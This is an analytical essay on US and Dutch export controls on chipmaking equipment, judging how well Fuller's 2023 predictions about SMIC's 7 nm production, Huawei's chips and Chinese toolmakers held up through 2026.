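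Loose licensing also explains the growth in SMIC's 7 nm capacity better than it explains the first chips. Patel and colleagues did not expect SMIC to finish equipping its first 7 nm factory until mid-2024, so machines that arrived in 2023 could add a great deal of capacity. Capacity affects how many phones and AI chips Huawei can produce, which matters more to the purpose of the controls than whether SMIC can make a 7 nm chip.

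### Had the controls failed?

Patel and colleagues concluded in their subtitle that "US Sanctions Have Failed". They agreed with Fuller that BIS was not enforcing its rules, but thought that enforcing them would not stop 7 nm production, because the ASML machines the rules allowed were good enough. They still believed that the United States and its allies could stop China's chip industry by restricting far more equipment, materials and servicing. Patel told TRT World that the US had ignored the loopholes because many industry insiders profited from selling tools to China.

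Commerce Department officials defended its record, saying they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to Koc and Hawkins. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, testified that the phone's chip performed worse than the one Huawei had years earlier, and that the controls were therefore "meaningful in slowing" China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*.

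Kendler's comparison is fair, but it supports a different policy from the one in dispute. TSMC made Huawei's earlier chip, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, on a 5 nm process, and Huawei lost access to TSMC because of the 2020 foundry rule. The comparison shows that this rule hurt Huawei, but it provides little evidence about whether the 2022 equipment controls hurt SMIC.

Hogan, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also thought the controls were working. She argued that because SMIC had reached 7 nm before October 2022, nobody should have expected the new rules to push it backward, and that the proper test was how much they slowed it down. This test is sensible, but her evidence that SMIC could not mass-produce the chip was weak. She pointed out that the phone had sold out almost immediately, but strong demand could explain that as easily as a small supply. She also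 cited analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who thought some of the phones might contain old TSMC chips from Huawei's stockpile.

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president who first proposed immersion lithography, thought the United States could not "completely prevent" China from improving its chips. In the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by ‘futile’ US sanctions*, he said SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with ASML machines it already had, and Washington should focus on keeping its lead in chip design. Fuller could accept much of this, since he also thought 5 nm was possible and saw the controls as a way to raise China's costs. But he was more optimistic than Lin about what strict controls could achieve, because SMIC would still need foreign parts, servicing and replacement machines.

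Fuller concluded that Washington had barely applied the controls. This explains how SMIC could make progress while Chinese toolmakers remained far behind, and it is consistent with the weak checks on where machines went. But if BIS was approving most of what SMIC wanted, neither SMIC's success nor its high costs can show whether strict controls would work.

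## What Fuller expected next, and what happened

Fuller thought SMIC would struggle to build on its 7 nm chip because Chinese firms could not make the machines it had bought abroad. SMIC's future therefore depended largely on how strictly the United States and its allies controlled those machines.

### Chinese toolmakers in 2023

Chinese firms had less than 3 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2021, by Fuller's figures. They had gained ground quickly at home since the first American sanctions, but mostly in machines for chips at 28 nm and above. His survey of the industry relied heavily on sales data from an unnamed investment bank.

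China's main hope in lithography was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). News reports had predicted a 28 nm machine from SMEE since 2021, and in 2023 they again predicted one by the end of the year. Fuller found only demonstration machines in the company's laboratory and none that a factory was using for mass production.

Chinese firms did better in deposition, which adds thin films to the wafer. Their share of Chinese foundries' purchases rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Most of the gain was in older processes and less critical steps. Fuller's figures for three Chinese chipmakers show how much the share depended on what a factory made:

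| Chipmaker and period | Main products | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC, 2021 | Advanced memory chips | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong, January–October 2022 | Mostly older logic chips | 38% | 14% |
| GTA, January–October 2022 | Power and analog chips | 87% | 53% |

Chinese firms had made almost as little progress in process control as in lithography.

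A Reuters report in October 2023 seemed to contradict this. Citing the Chinese investment bank Huatai, it said Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of the year. Fuller checked Huatai's data and found that it counted the number of machines rather than their value. The data also left out most of the advanced factories. The only SMIC plant included, at Shaoxing, made much older chips.

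Fuller expected the controls to cause what he called a Galapagos effect, after the islands whose animals evolved in isolation. Toolmakers improve their machines by working with the most advanced chipmakers. Chinese toolmakers had few links with TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and the controls kept their Chinese customers from catching up with those companies. The toolmakers might therefore equip China's older factories while the rest of the industry moved further ahead.

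In his DIIS brief, Fuller argued that chips differed from satellites, where American controls had prompted China to build a successful industry of its own. Other countries had been willing to help China with satellites, he wrote, and that industry suited large state-run projects. Only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had the chipmaking technology China needed, and all three had agreed to restrict it.

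Fuller also argued in the brief that China's equipment market was shrinking, from 22–25 percent of world sales at its peak in 2022 to a projected 20 percent in 2023. But by November he himself was describing a surge in Chinese purchases, and in 2024 China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A market this large makes isolation less of a handicap for Chinese toolmakers.

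### The October 2023 rules

BIS revised its controls on 17 October 2023, after Commerce Secretary Raimondo promised Congress a response to the phone. Fuller thought the new rules were stricter on lithography but looser on much of the other equipment.

The American rules were stricter on overlay, the alignment between printed layers. The Dutch limit of 1.5 nm, which applied when one machine printed both layers, did not cover ASML's 1980Di. The American rules raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which covered the 1980Di and the model before it. They also lowered the minimum American content for lithography machines from 25 percent to any amount above zero.

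Fuller thought these limits could keep Chinese logic chips from advancing beyond 14 nm if BIS enforced them. He expected ASML to keep selling the 1980Di, but with software that prevented customers from using it for 7 nm chips.

Other changes to the rules worried Fuller, and an industry contact called the revisions a "hot mess". The rules now covered certain equipment "designed for" making advanced chips, rather than equipment "capable of" making them. A supplier could therefore hope to sell a machine intended for older chips even if it worked well at 7 nm. Research factories could buy restricted equipment, and Fuller doubted that Washington could control where it went afterwards. Many spare parts were also exempt.

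Parts were still a concern in November 2025, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes for chipmaking tools "and their Subcomponents". At the hearing, McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, called for stronger controls.

Fuller gives two dates for the start of the Dutch controls, September 2023 and the beginning of 2024, and there are grounds for both. The Dutch license requirement took effect on 1 September 2023, but ASML said it had licenses to keep shipping the machines until the end of the year, so the later date was what mattered to a Chinese factory waiting for a machine.

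### Three scenarios

Fuller ended his article with three possible futures, which differed mainly in how readily BIS granted licenses:

- Strict controls. SMIC would get no new advanced machines, and those it had would gradually wear out without proper servicing. Its most advanced process would eventually fall back from 7 nm to 14 nm. To recover, China would need its own DUV immersion machine and replacements for many American tools.
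- Some licensing. Washington would tolerate a limited trade through loopholes and middlemen, and Chinese firms would take over the servicing, perhaps with quiet help from the foreign suppliers. SMIC could keep its 7 nm line running and perhaps expand it. Fuller thought 5 nm was "within the realm of possibility" on the machines it already had.
- Loose licensing. BIS would go on approving sales as freely as in the third quarter of 2023, and SMIC could expand its advanced production on a large scale.

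Fuller considered loose licensing much less likely than the other two, because Raimondo had promised to tighten up and neither party in Congress would welcome a large expansion at SMIC. He set no date for the return to 14 nm, which makes that forecast hard to disprove. But he expected the machines China bought in 2023 to help it for about a year.

### What the governments did

Washington at first moved toward strict controls. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had written to American suppliers in late 2023, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. Fuller had wanted this kind of enforcement.

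Broader controls followed in December 2024. They covered 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. announces new export controls against China's chip industry*. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, throughout China. The American Enterprise Institute notes that they limited software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning. Fuller had expected roughly this kind of software restriction, but ASML had sold China many machines in the meantime.

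Chinese companies took about 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or roughly 90 by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate. Most were from the 1980Fi series, a later version of the model that Fuller thought the 2.4 nm threshold would block. The threshold did not block them because the controls still depended heavily on the buyer. A factory could usually get the machine if it was not on a restricted list or if it made older chips. The Netherlands widened its own controls only in September 2024.

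Fuller's prediction about licensing was therefore more accurate than his prediction about supply. BIS did become stricter with SMIC, but China bought a large stock of foreign machines anyway. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes "rampant stockpiling" in the two years before the December 2024 rules. SemiAnalysis concluded after two years of controls that China's chip companies were thriving and that evasion was widespread.

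The technology has also spread beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government directed SMIC to license its two newest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong. Fuller had listed Hua Hong among the makers of older chips, and his scenarios for advanced logic concerned only SMIC. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by April 2026 the Commerce Department had moved to stop some American equipment from reaching Hua Hong as well. Hua Hong was not under American trade sanctions at the time, so suppliers had been freer to sell to it than to SMIC.

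The Trump administration's largest change to the controls came in November 2026 and mainly concerned chips and computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the new rule stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

The main proposal on equipment is the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress. It would stop sales of DUV immersion machines to China, end support for those already there, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Negotiations over the text continued in late November, and the act's supporters planned to attach it to the annual defense bill,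 according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The bill would also go further than Fuller recommended in 2023. His DIIS brief opposed extending the controls to older chips as "excessively punitive", and a ban on immersion machines for all of China would affect many factories that make those chips.

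The bill would create something close to Fuller's first scenario, which nobody has yet tried in full. ASML still often services its DUV machines in China, so SMIC's continued 7 nm production does not prove him wrong that a complete ban on servicing would push it back to 14 nm. But American rules have barred Americans from servicing advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, and four years later wear on SMIC's American machines has not stopped its 7 nm production. SMIC must have found parts and technicians elsewhere, or needed them less than Fuller supposed.

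### SMIC's processes since the Mate 60

SMIC took more than two years to move on from the process it used for the Mate 60. The processor in Huawei's Mate 70, which went on sale in late 2024, was made on N+2, the same 7 nm process as the Kirin 9000S, although earlier reports had described it as a 6 nm chip. In May 2025, a Huawei laptop revived rumors of a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that its processor was also made on N+2.

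The next process, N+3, appeared in the Mate 80 series at the end of 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and says it falls well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as approaching the 5 nm class. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first is more useful for judging whether SMIC had reached 5 nm.

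Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip in more detail. They calculated that N+3 can fit 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. SMIC reached this density by reducing the pitch of the lowest wiring layer to 32.5 nm, which meant doubling the lines twice.

Despite its density, the Kirin 9030 Pro performed only about as well as the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier. On a test of integer calculations, one of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to Huawei's core designs, so the manufacturing process does not explain all of it.

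They estimate that a further process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to TSMC's first 5 nm process. Each change N+4 would need is plausible, but the changes together would make it harder to develop than N+3. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC is already running 5 nm pilot production. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

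Fuller's cautious view of 5 nm has held up so far. SMIC has made real progress toward 5 nm without EUV, but three years after his article it had not put a 5 nm chip into a Huawei phone. The pressure to keep trying comes partly from Huawei. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been pushed to use its foreign equipment to the limit for Huawei's most advanced designs.

Huawei also found a way to add transistors without a new process. The Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, stacks two pieces of silicon and connects them vertically (TechNode, 2026). Photographs of the chip showed two pieces of about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). One analyst identified the logic piece as N+3 and the memory piece as N+2, which would mean Huawei's newest phone processor still relies partly on the Mate 60's process. Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license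 patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower piece is mostly memory and input-output circuits.

According to Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, Huawei reports a 55 percent gain in transistor density on the same process. By Huawei's count, density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. But Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. Each layer averages about 119 million per square millimeter, fewer than the previous chip's single layer. The gain came from stacking, which Fuller's scenarios did not include, and SMIC did not need a better lithography machine to achieve it.

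### Capacity and AI chips

SMIC's production has grown more than Fuller's middle scenario suggested. TD Cowen put its 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2025, and AI Central reports that SMIC planned to double its capacity in 2026. Fuller had associated large expansion with loose licensing, but SMIC expanded after BIS had become stricter with its advanced plant. Machines that China had bought earlier or that suppliers could still sell to other factories helped SMIC expand.

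Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei shipped 800,000. Kessler was describing production capacity, whereas most of the chips Huawei shipped used silicon that TSMC had made earlier, so the higher figure is poor evidence of what SMIC could make.

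Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million pieces of logic silicon for AI chips is a better test, because the company is running out of TSMC-made silicon. If each piece measures about 400 mm², the size Epoch AI gives for Huawei's 2026 chip, about 143 fit on a wafer. At the two defect rates implied by earlier estimates, 0.14 and 0.4 per square centimeter, Huawei would need between about 1,600 and 4,600 wafers a month. SMIC could supply that from its 2025 capacity, but it would have fewer wafers left for phones.

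Lithography machines were probably not the main limit on SMIC's output by then. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one of ASML's machines can make up to 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. At 80 passes per wafer, the 90 or so machines that China bought in 2024 could process 2.7 million wafers a year, about eleven times SMIC's estimated output of 7 nm wafers in 2025. The machines don't run continuously, and many went to factories making older chips, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SMIC was short of something else, such as etching and inspection machines or experience. This supports Fuller's view that a single Chinese lithography machine would not free SMIC from foreign suppliers.

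China's output is still only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, according to the American Enterprise Institute. How fast it can grow is uncertain. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict American controls on AI chips and computing power, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production expands slowly, and five times as much if it expands quickly.

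### Chinese tools since 2023

Chinese toolmakers have continued to gain customers. Estimates for 2024 and 2025 put their share of equipment purchases in China at 25 to 35 percent. The controls encouraged this. Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that the restrictions had accelerated China's effort to make its own equipment, with Huawei and SMIC leading it. Fuller gave this possibility too little weight in his Galapagos argument. Chinese toolmakers could not work with TSMC, but they gained a 7 nm customer at home with a strong reason to help them improve.

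An overall share can rise a lot without much progress in lithography or process control, where Fuller saw the greatest difficulty. His DIIS brief cited a survey by the bank UBS in which 97 percent of respondents expected Chinese firms to achieve a market breakthrough in non-critical equipment. Only 3 percent expected one in critical equipment within three years, a period that ended in 2026.

The closest thing to such a breakthrough in lithography is a Chinese immersion machine that SMIC has been testing. It was designed for 28 nm chips, but the American Enterprise Institute says SMIC is using it for 7 nm work with multi-patterning. If the machine proves reliable enough for mass production, it will remove part of the barrier that Fuller described.

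Chinese factories are still buying from ASML. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026 and strong demand there to continue into 2027, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML's chief financial officer said the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese rivals. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the recent growth of Chinese toolmakers makes the warning credible.

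China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.
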